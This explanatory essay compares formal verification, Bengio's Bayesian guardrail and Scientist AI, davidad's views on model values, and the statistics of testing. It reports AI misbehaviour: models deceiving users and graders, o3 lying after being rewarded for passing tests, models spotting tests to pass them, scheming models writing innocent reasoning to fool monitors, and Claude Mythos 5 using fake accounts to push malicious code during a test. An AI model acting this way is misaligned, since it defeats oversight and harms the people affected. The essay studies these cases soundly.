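ARIA describes the handover to Nora Ammann in spring 2026 as a normal transition. Its programme directors typically serve for three years, and Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so the handover does not by itself suggest disagreement.

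In her new thesis, which ARIA published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the original programme had tried to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. She considers a timely international consensus less likely now, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA's programme page adds that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can help attackers as well as defenders. A gatekeeper around the grid's own controller will not stop a stranger from downloading such a model and using it to attack the grid, but verified software inside the grid might. Ammann's programme has therefore moved close to Omohundro's position that people should secure what an AI could attack because they cannot control every AI.

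The new thesis starts with cybersecurity, partly because formal verification has already worked there. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained red-team attacks. The proofs covered every case in the model of the system, and the attacks' failure gave some evidence that the model resembled the real machine.

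ARIA's 2026 funding call copies this arrangement. One group of teams will build and verify security-critical components, and another will do adversarial evaluation. The programme began by arguing that red-teaming gives too little assurance, but it now plans to fund red-teaming as an extra layer that can reveal false assumptions behind a proof.

The approach also now depends more openly on alignment. Ammann wants AI agents to do most of the modelling and proving without anyone trusting them blindly, but she writes that the benefit still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme will monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will stay steerable through 2030.

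She has good reason to worry about this. As AI takes over the proving, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions, and they may have to review thousands of pages that an AI drafted. A helpful AI would point out a gap in a specification, but a hostile one might hide it where no proof checker would detect it. The proof therefore increasingly depends on alignment training, as it does on measurements.

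### Why davidad thinks models are heading towards good values

Davidad's views had been changing in ways the programme's documents do not mention. He grew up believing that a superhumanly intelligent machine would also be superhumanly wise. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. The program learned Go without human examples and surpassed an earlier version that had learned from people. If a machine could become that capable without learning anything from humans, it could also become dangerous without learning their values. In 2022, he put the probability of doom above 70%.

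In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, from January 2026, davidad debated his new view with Alfour. Davidad believes that goodness is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that very different minds would all arrive at if they thought for long enough, much as the Babylonians and the Chinese both found how to solve quadratic equations. He thinks that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, language models grasped this concept instead of merely copying human opinions.

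He set out what follows from this in a second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He and Vals (the pen name of a teacher and board member at the French Centre for AI Safety) discuss whether current models are "in the right basin". Just as a ball anywhere on the side of a valley will roll to the bottom, davidad thinks that a model with roughly the right values will end up with better ones as it reflects on them and improves itself. He does not claim that current models are already at the bottom. A model can have learned what goodness is without acting on it by default, let alone when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

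In the conversation with Vals, he gave the remaining risk as 5–8%, which he called unacceptable. By July he put the probability of doom below 5%. He divided it into five risks of roughly one percentage point each:

- He could be wrong that AI tends towards wisdom.
- Solar farms could outcompete agriculture for land, leaving people without food.
- Someone could use AI to make an exceptionally deadly biological weapon.
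- A country could launch a military strike in the mistaken belief that its AI gave it a decisive advantage.
- Two powerful and violent coalitions of AIs could go to war.

The total excludes some outcomes that many readers would expect it to include. Davidad separately gives a 20–30% chance of a "somewhat dystopian concentration of power", which he does not count as doom. He also thinks that biological humans will inevitably lose power to AI gradually, and that this need not be bad. Someone who regards permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe could accept all his forecasts and still put the risk far above 5%.

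Davidad gives the first item in the list, a disaster caused by his theory about AI values being wrong, only about a 1% chance. That is also surprisingly small, given how heavily his optimism depends on the theory.

### The evidence he can share and the evidence he cannot

Some of his evidence comes from published experiments on emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained language models on insecure computer code and the models then began to praise Hitler in unrelated conversations. Davidad infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction, so training on one kind of good behaviour should also encourage other kinds. That is plausible, but the experiments showed bad behaviour spreading, not good behaviour. If a little careless training can spoil a model's character so widely, that is also a reason for concern.

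He also compares models trained in different ways. He calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar" and blames training that rewarded it heavily for passing automatic tests. He thinks better of Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on an AI judge that graded answers against written principles. The two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish that the training method made the difference. Davidad regards Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as steps in the wrong direction, and the later Claude Fable 5 as a recovery.

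He believes companies will correct such mistakes because misaligned products do not sell. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, doubted this, pointing out that Claude, which many users consider the best-aligned model, had played ruthlessly in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. Davidad said this was because Anthropic tells Claude during some of its training that it is in an evaluation and may break the rules, which teaches it that rules do not count in simulations. He admitted he could not prove this. He also thought the practice was a mistake, since an AI can never be sure that it is in a simulation.

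Talking to the models persuaded davidad most. He told Alfour that existing benchmarks do not capture goodness well, and that question-and-answer tests do not capture it at all. But he thought a few people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, himself included, could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

In July, he called this evidence "radically empirical", so dependent on direct experience that he couldn't "even transfer the evidence". He said it would be wrong for listeners to change their minds because he was so convinced. He suggested that they spend about $50 on long, curious conversations with several models and see for themselves.

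By the standard of his 2024 thesis, this evidence is weaker than an ordinary evaluation, because it comes from a finite set of questions that one person chose and does not even yield a percentage. Davidad also observes that capable models often suspect they are being tested and become guarded, so they may be showing him what they think he wants to see. His warning is honest and explains why he changed his own priorities, but it also means that nobody else can use his strongest evidence to decide whether to deploy a model.

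### Alfour's dissent

Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that coordinate efforts to slow AI, disputes the theory and the method. He thinks that neither humans nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of goodness, and that people's moral judgement works in familiar situations but fails badly outside them. He argues that if morality were like calculus, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions by now. Davidad replied that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that the rule of law and the right to life are comparable early successes.

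Alfour and davidad agreed that current models often deceive their users. Alfour said they regularly lied to him in chats and when writing code, and he expected a society of a million copies of Claude to lie to him too. Davidad blamed this on rewarding models for passing tests and on the hostile instructions many companies give them. These causes may be fixable, but they come from the same commercial pressures that davidad expects to improve alignment.

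Alfour's objection to the method is harder to answer. He argues that people's associations, tastes and sense of who is right adjust to whatever they spend time with, and that the brain has almost no defence against this. Long experience with language models could therefore make someone a worse judge of them. Davidad conceded part of this, saying that he would have stayed away from the models if protecting his own judgement had been his top priority, and that some people should avoid them as a precaution.

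Alfour would take more notice of an evaluation that put models into many realistic moral situations and recorded whether they acted well. He also doubts that how a model talks about morality is a good guide to how it would use power, because much of human morality is built into institutions. Most people, including many who speak well about ethics, would rule badly if they had great power.

Alfour and davidad found some common ground on formal verification. When Alfour said that even a million copies of Claude should not be used in critical systems, davidad answered "definitely not without requiring them to use formal verification tools". So although he was optimistic about AI values, he did not think an AI's character was enough reason to trust it with a power grid.

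Vals asked why anyone should rely on such impressions instead of pausing, which would lower the risk on almost any theory. Davidad had argued that it was too late to pause, because openly available models were already close to dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and stopping would leave attackers with powerful tools and defenders without better ones. He thought the world would have been better off pausing in 2023. In July he added that a well-coordinated humanity should still pause for about 12 years, which he thought could bring the risk down to 2%, but he saw almost no chance of that happening.

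### What aligned AIs would use proofs for

davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that all the players with dangerous amounts of computing power would agree to use AI safely. He gave up this assumption for two reasons. First, Reuters reported late in 2025 that China had a large project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Once China's leaders could hope to succeed, they had less reason to accept a slowdown. Second, alignment seemed to be going well, so each side feared its own AI less than it feared the other side breaking a deal.

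By July 2026, davidad also thought his plan would have needed to be ready already. In 2022, he had estimated that it would take five to ten years, which meant 2027 to 2032.

He now expects both rogue AIs and many aligned ones. He hopes that the aligned AIs will cooperate, because "every good AI is good in the same way", while rogue AIs will find it harder because they have different goals. A coalition of aligned AIs could write verified operating systems for phones and computers, verify the isolation between browser tabs, and design factories that provably produce only protective equipment.

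Davidad thinks the aligned AIs can form a strong coalition only if they can prove things to one another. Suppose one AI writes a piece of an operating system and another has to build on it. If the first AI supplies a proof certificate, the second can check it. But the second also has to confirm that the running program is the one the proof describes, and Ammann lists doing so as an unsolved problem.

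Such a proof lets the second AI use the first one's work without trusting it, but it does not show whether the first AI has good values. A rogue AI could contribute good software with a valid proof and cause trouble elsewhere. The coalition would still need some other way to decide which AIs to admit, and davidad does not describe one in detail.

Davidad relies on the coalition's size to protect it from AIs that defect. If 20 AIs work together and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he says, a majority will never defect. He is right if the failures are independent, since the chance of 11 or more defecting on the same day is then about 2 in 10²⁸. But copies of one model may share a flaw. If one event could make all 20 defect at once, and it had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each day, the chance of it happening within a year would be about 31%.

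Davidad thinks that giving the AIs different standing instructions would probably make them varied enough, and that using models from different companies would help further. But if his explanation of Claude's ruthlessness is right, different models may be essential, because a habit learned in training can persist under many sets of instructions.

He admitted to "a bit of a gap" in his account of how the coalition would begin. He expected it to take at least several months, and probably a year or two, before the coalition could defend against attackers.

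### Davidad's ranking and the programme's

| Method | Davidad's view in 2024 | Davidad's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A condition for using superhuman AI | Needed in critical systems, and a tool for cooperation |
| Alignment training | Unreliable, even with other techniques | The main reason to expect a good outcome |
| Evaluations | Too narrow to justify releasing a model | Poor measures of whether a model is good |
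| International agreement | Needed to make everyone use safe methods | Realistic only for limiting misuse |

Davidad moved from proof to training, without becoming much more favourable to other empirical methods. He dismissed as doomed and unnecessary the popular form of oversight in which people or AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A scheming model would simply write something innocent. Yet he said that if people had a complete textbook of alignment techniques and applied all of them, the chance of a misaligned AI would be zero. In 2024, he had been unwilling to rely on any combination of the techniques then available. He might say that the techniques have improved, but he offers no proof that the chance would be zero, a claim about as strong as anything Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about proof.

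When davidad gave Vals a list of ways to reduce risk, he still put formal verification first. He wanted AI agents to build verified hardware and software on a huge scale, partly to remove the mistakes and deceptions that remain in their work. He said he was taking the programme in this direction.

Davidad's theory that AI models have discovered goodness is not part of the programme. Ammann treats alignment as an open question to monitor. In her examples, the parties who need to trust each other's proofs are mostly organisations, such as a regulator that receives a safety case from a supplier. Davidad, now a technical advisor, expects many of the users to be aligned AIs. The same tools could serve both groups. If he is wrong about the models' values, his coalition may never form, but a verified firewall would still block the attacks that its specification covers.

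## How Bengio combines a probabilistic guardrail with other safeguards

Bengio's guardrail is a second AI system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Davidad's gatekeeper would instead have let an AI act only after a checker accepted a proof certificate. Bengio has proved theorems about when people could rely on the guardrail's estimates, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build a system to make them.

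### A cautious choice among theories

Nobody can test an AI in every situation it might meet, so in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing each action when an AI suggests it. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the evidence so far. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the one person who correctly sees a danger. If the committee always defers to its most worried member, it never underestimates a danger, but a large committee would forbid almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider both how worried each member is and how plausible that member's theory is.

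The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each theory is, starting from a prior probability. When new data arrive, it multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These rescaled values are the theories' posterior probabilities.

Suppose an AI agent wants to update the software that controls the pressure tank, and the guardrail has three theories about the update.

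| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of a burst if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It makes the valve slow | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| It can jam the valve open | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The products add up to 0.0087, which is the average chance of a burst. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 that used this average would allow the update. The cautious rule uses only the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the jammed-valve theory, which is only 1% likely to be true but gives a 60% chance of a burst, so the guardrail blocks the update.

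### What the bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues want to be sure that the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the theory the rule picks. The rule multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the largest product, so the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. If the true theory is also at least as probable as the chosen one, the chosen theory must give an equal or higher chance of harm, so the guardrail does not underestimate the risk.

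It can do so while the true theory still looks improbable. Suppose a jammed valve would cause a burst only 10% of the time instead of 60%. The jammed-valve theory's product then falls to 0.001, so the rule picks the slow-valve theory and the guardrail allows the update at an estimated risk of 2%. If the update does jam the valve, the real risk is 10%, twice the threshold.

More data should fix this, because the true theory tends to gain probability as evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues prove that it eventually overtakes every other theory if it is on the guardrail's list with a prior above zero, no two theories make identical predictions, and the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, so nobody using the guardrail would know whether they had enough.

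The condition about independent draws is unrealistic for an agent, because its actions change what it sees next. Another theorem drops this condition. In this version, the guardrail keeps a shortlist of theories and uses the highest chance of harm that any of them gives. To stay on the list, a theory must have at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. In the original tank example, the slow-valve theory has a probability of 0.09 out of a combined 0.99, or about 9%, and the jammed-valve theory has 0.01 out of 1, or 1%. The guardrail allows the update if α is 5%, which removes the jammed-valve theory from the list, but blocks it if α is 0.5%, which keeps that theory on.

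Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory has at least a 99% chance of staying on the shortlist forever if α is less than 1% of that theory's prior probability. This guarantee covers every decision at once, but the prior may be extremely small. In Bengio's later design, each extra bit needed to write a theory down roughly halves its prior. A theory that takes only 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, would start at around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be below about 10⁻³². With α that small, the shortlist would include a vast number of far-fetched theories, some of which would make almost any action look dangerous. Developers could apply the guarantee starting after the system had learned from a lot of data, when the true theory should be more probable, but they would not know how much more.

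Even a correct bound applies to only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each action carries a 10% risk, 25 actions together carry a risk of about 93%.

### The exploding slot machine

They tried these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns serves as a theory. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. An agent gets up to 25 pulls and learns about the pattern from its winnings.

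Over 10,000 rounds per setting, the results depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every pull, so the agent won little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and smaller winnings, sometimes the opposite. The product rule from the tank example was about as strict as the longest shortlists.

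The experiment shows that the cautious rules can prevent disasters, though with a major drawback, but not that they work better than simple averaging. The test was also easier than real use, because a computer can calculate the exact probability of each of 1,024 theories, and nobody can do that for theories about the real world.

### From the theorem to a trained network

Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the probabilities, so the network only approximates the posterior, the chance of harm under each theory and the search for a cautious theory. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list the effect of these approximations among six open problems. They also list the risk that the agent learns which dangerous actions the network wrongly rates as safe.

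The inequality is a theorem whose proof a machine could check, but it describes an ideal reasoner, not the network a company would deploy. The tank controller's certificate is about the program that will run, so a small checker can reject the certificate if it contains a mistake. When a network outputs a 2% risk estimate, no short calculation can confirm that an ideal reasoner would have reached the same figure. On the joint paper's scale, this is the weaker, asymptotic kind of guarantee.

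In return, the guardrail can account for uncertainties that a proof leaves out. The tank's proof assumed that the valve would close. A Bayesian guardrail could assign a 1% probability to sludge keeping the valve open and act on that estimate, but only if one of its theories included sludge.

The guardrail also needs no formal definition of harm. People could describe harm in ordinary language, and the system would treat each interpretation of their words as another uncertain hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues noticed that "harm occurred" and "someone recorded that harm occurred" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so the system cannot learn which one people meant, however much data it has. They propose keeping both hypotheses and counting tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

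### A predictor with nothing to gain

An AI guardrail is of little use if its own goals favor letting an action through. LawZero's launch announcement (2025) cited evidence that leading models were developing deception and self-preservation, and a company that uses one such model to monitor another may have two systems it can't trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without trying to influence them.

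The 2025 paper attributes dangerous agency to a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its designers would try to remove its goals, and it could act only by answering questions. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make long-term scheming harder.

LawZero's approach differs from today's language models mainly in its training data. Those models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up the drives of the people who wrote it. LawZero would label text from nearly every source as a claim that somebody made. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society stated something in 2025, and then look for the best explanation of why it did. LawZero would present only things like measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs as plain fact. People could then ask the system how likely a statement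 is to be true, instead of what a person would say about it.

The other change is to the feedback the system gets in training. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, the prediction makes depositors panic, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the system for being right, they would be training it to make predictions that come true because it made them. LawZero would train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its answers cause. Bengio calls this property consequence invariance.

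### The bound on training a dangerous predictor

Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive a limit on the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They sort all possible predictors into bands by accuracy score. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

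Very few untrained networks forecast accurately, but training routinely finds ones that do because it rewards accuracy. It could likewise find dangerous predictors even if they are rare at the start. This is why Bengio and colleagues have to compare predictors within bands of equal score, and argue that nothing in training favours the dangerous ones among them.

Once they assume that C is limited, the proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and they concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

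Bengio and colleagues describe this figure as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. The mistakes might not be independent, because one blind spot could produce them all. If one predictor in 100 consistently underrated slow emotional manipulation, the dangerous share might be near 1%. They argue that broad errors would lower a predictor's accuracy score and move it to another band. But R is the share in the worst band, so moving such predictors helps only if they are also rare in that band.

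The bound also compares the trained system with an ideal reasoner that has the same data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal reasoner may miss it too. Many small risks can also add up to a large one. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of disaster by less than 2%, and a system gives 1,000 answers that each raise them by 1%. If these increases compound, odds of one in a million become roughly one in 50. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who deploys the system must separately check, or assume, that small risks do not accumulate in this way.

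Bengio and colleagues suggest that red-teamers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Bengio thus uses tests to help support his own guarantee, while saying they have the same limit as tests of today's models.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". That case covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. The paper also leaves much of the engineering open. For example, it lists what the labelling of the training data must achieve but gives no finished method.

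### Add-on, research tool and replacement

In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed that scientists use Scientist AI to form hypotheses and choose experiments, that companies use it as a guardrail around existing agents, and that researchers use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They would have preferred the world to develop this kind of AI instead of general-purpose agents, but they offered the guardrail in case society "chooses to go ahead" with agents anyway.

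By 2026, Bengio was planning agents of his own. In an April interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that people could ask an honest predictor how likely an action was to achieve a user's goal while staying safe, and then use the answers to choose actions. He believed that the same mathematics would provide the same kind of guarantee for such an agent. The paper he published in July, however, leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

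Bengio treats the guardrail as one safeguard among several. In 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that it "complements other safety mechanisms". Companies could use it alongside the red-teaming and other checks they already run before release, and it could help with those checks by inventing stress tests. They doubted that it would guarantee absolute safety around a powerful agent that hid its goals, but they thought it would add a valuable line of defence. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes a design in which the predictor might assess a proposed software patch, while partly independent controls elsewhere in the system guard against its mistakes.

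Bengio told Wiblin that "we should try multiple approaches" because the stakes are so high. He also said he spent nearly all his research time on his own approach because he did not see a better path at the moment. His argument for diversity is partly an argument for his own project. He said it would be foolish to put all the money into one approach, by which he meant patching current systems with monitors that nobody trusts. He wants his approach to get a larger share of the effort, as the joint paper also proposes, and this is incompatible with the claim that only proof deserves major effort.

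Bengio has a low opinion of some other approaches. In 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that strategies based on evaluations "do not provide any form of safety guarantee" when they find nothing wrong. He is harsher about alignment training, which he regards as one of the causes of the problem. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argues that a model rewarded for human approval may learn to flatter or deceive the people who judge it. Tegmark and Omohundro call alignment training valuable but inadequate, whereas Bengio wants to change the principles behind it.

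Bengio is much more positive about monitoring, since his guardrail is a monitor, but he wants the monitor to be honest by design. He also wants interpretability built in, so Scientist AI would give its reasons as a chain of plain statements, each with a probability, and people could question any step. He considers laws and treaties indispensable too, because someone could turn a safe predictor into an unguarded agent just by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

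Bengio therefore ranks honest predictors first and treats evaluations, red-teaming and ordinary monitors as useful additional safeguards. He would accept today's alignment training only if nothing better were available. He does not rank international agreements with these methods because he thinks every technical method needs them.

### Two documents he wrote with others

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned to summarise the evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They warn that pre-release tests do not reliably show how a system will behave in use, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. They also describe defence in depth, which means layering safeguards because every current one has weaknesses. But their task was to assess the evidence, not to recommend policies or favour one method.

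The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which Bengio and Tegmark helped write, groups research priorities into assessing risks (including evaluations), building trustworthy systems (including guaranteed safety by design), and controlling systems after deployment (including monitoring). It presents these groups as layers that support one another.

Both documents show that Bengio is willing to publicly endorse a broad mix of methods. They are weaker evidence of how he ranks those methods, because each document had to satisfy many people who disagree. His own papers are better evidence of his ranking, and they are more critical of current practice than a consensus document could easily be.

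### More hopeful about the method than about the world

In January 2026, Bengio said his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He told Wiblin in April that the main reason was about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety. He had come to think that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control.

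His public warnings grew more urgent over the following months, after AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. In September, he wrote in his blog post that such behaviour could become more severe as AI improves, unless developers revisit how they train the most advanced models. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He warned again in November, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

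Yet in October, Bengio (2026) wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he had "never been more confident" of being on a path to AI that remains under human control. He also urged employees of the leading companies to leave, said that none of these companies was prepared to build AI safely, and doubted that governments would regulate them in time. These statements are consistent if he means LawZero's path, since he could be more confident that a safe design exists without being more confident that the leading companies will use it.

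That confidence rests mainly on theory. The 2024 experiment did not show a clear advantage for the cautious rules, and the 2026 paper leaves several of its main assumptions to be tested in future experiments. Mathematical progress gives Bengio fair reason to be more hopeful about his project, but others have less reason to share his optimism until LawZero trains a system and publishes the results.

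### Objections and replies

A model may represent a truth internally and still report something else. Researchers call the task of getting it to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio's main reply, in his keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that an honest predictor may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people could trust it when it was confident and be careful when it was not. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues concede that the network might still contain beliefs it could not put into words. They argue that a hidden schemer would have to either reveal itself in its explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which their bound makes improbable. This argument therefore also depends on R being small.

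*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a more general objection, with a proof that no program can block every dangerous action an AI might run on a computer while allowing every harmless one. The reasoning resembles Rice's theorem and has a similar limit, because Bengio does not need a perfect filter. His guardrail may block harmless actions when it is unsure. The theorem does mean that a guardrail that blocks every dangerous action will always block some harmless ones too. The first open problem in his 2024 paper is how often the guardrail would do this, and in the slot-machine experiment it did so very often.

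People and agents can also misread a guardrail that works as designed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that was about to file a dispute over a removed video. It consulted a guardrail called SafePred, which is not LawZero's, and received a risk score of zero. The agent took this to mean that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with its plan. Bengio's guardrail would reduce this danger by blocking actions instead of giving advice, but a low score would still cover only the harms that somebody had asked about.

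A clever agent might also search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it watches. By April 2026, Bengio had also proposed using the same model as both agent and guardrail and asking it different kinds of questions. The agent would then have no reason to deceive the guardrail, but the two would share every mistaken belief. If the agent wrongly thought a chemical was harmless, the guardrail would too. Defence in depth would therefore still require a check from outside the model.

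Wiblin doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than its competitors, since the companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the idea, as he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. He argued that a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. This is plausible but needs to be demonstrated. LawZero plans to train small models in the new way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size.

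The hardest objection for Bengio to answer is that Scientist AI may arrive too late. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars to train. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times. Bengio replied to Wiblin that with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success.

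Since 2025, Bengio has also pursued a shorter-term plan alongside the long-term one. LawZero would fine-tune an existing language model to explain and predict harm more honestly. That would be much quicker and cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply, because the model would already have learned to imitate people. If dangerous agents arrive before the long-term plan is complete, his guardrail will therefore be an ordinary trained monitor, and people will have to judge it by its test results.

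## Whether the concessions undercut the case against testing

All four advocates of proof would rely on tests somewhere. Omohundro calls testing a good first pass, Tegmark wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities, davidad planned software that would support red-teaming, and Bengio would have red-teamers search for dangerous predictors. Yet all four also say that tests are not good enough for advanced AI. Whether they contradict themselves depends on which of these claims they are making:

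- Tests give no assurance, so a model that passes is no more likely to be safe than it was before.
- Tests give no guarantee, however much assurance they give.
- Tests give some assurance, but too little for very capable systems.

The advocates' own wordings are spread across all three.

| Source | Wording | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence" | No assurance, if read literally |
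| Davidad's thesis for ARIA, on evaluations | "very little confidence" about prompts the tests left out | Too little assurance |
| The same thesis, on red-teaming | "very little assurance" about behaviour outside the test coverage | Too little assurance |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, on experimental tests alone | "insufficient for producing such safety guarantees" | No guarantee |
| The same paper, on current practice | "insufficient for safety critical applications" | Too little assurance |
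| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | "do not provide any form of safety guarantee" | No guarantee |

Only the 2023 sentence denies that tests give any assurance, and it conflicts with the sentence before it, where Tegmark and Omohundro call passing evaluations a necessary condition for safety. If passing is necessary, then every safe system passes, and as long as even a few dangerous ones fail, passing makes a system more likely to be safe. They probably meant the much weaker, true claim that passing does not prove safety.

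Davidad was more careful and limited his complaint to situations the tests do not cover. He noted that an evaluation that uncovers a problem can give people confidence that the problem exists.

How much assurance is "too little" depends on what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to limit how often harmful events of each size may happen in a year, and they call these limits a societal risk curve. A test could therefore be good enough for an AI that suggests recipes but far too weak for one that runs a power grid.

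### How much a pass tells people

Bayes' rule, which Bengio's guardrail also uses, shows how much a test result should change a belief. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models awaiting release are dangerous. All 900 safe models pass the tests, but so do half of the dangerous ones. Then 50 of the 950 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 5.3%. Most people would still refuse to release a model at that level of risk, but the tests have cut the risk almost in half, so the claim that tests give no assurance is false.

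Passing a test is almost no evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 98 of those notice the test and behave well. If all 900 safe models also pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.8%.

Extra tests may not help. If each test caught half of the remaining dangerous models, five tests in a row would bring the chance down to about 0.3%. But if the same 98 models recognise every test, the chance stays at 9.8% however many tests are run.

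Passing a test can even be evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and these recognise every test and always pass, while the safe models fail 10% of the time by mistake. Then 910 models pass, including all 100 dangerous ones, so a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 11%.

To interpret a pass, people therefore need to know how often a dangerous model would pass. Researchers can study this by making dangerous models on purpose and checking whether testers catch them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, did this with models trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its intentions would probably pass more often.

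People usually learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

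Nine failures in 43 runs are more than enough to show a serious problem. If none of the 43 runs had failed, people could have concluded only that the failure rate under those conditions was probably below about 7%.

The advocates' case against testing relies heavily on test results, such as the experiment in which deceptive models kept their deception through safety training. They can consistently trust a test that finds a problem and still doubt that passing a test shows a model is safe.

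### How many clean runs people would need

The 7% figure comes from a calculation. If a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any p that makes this chance less than 5%, which leaves a maximum of about 3/n.

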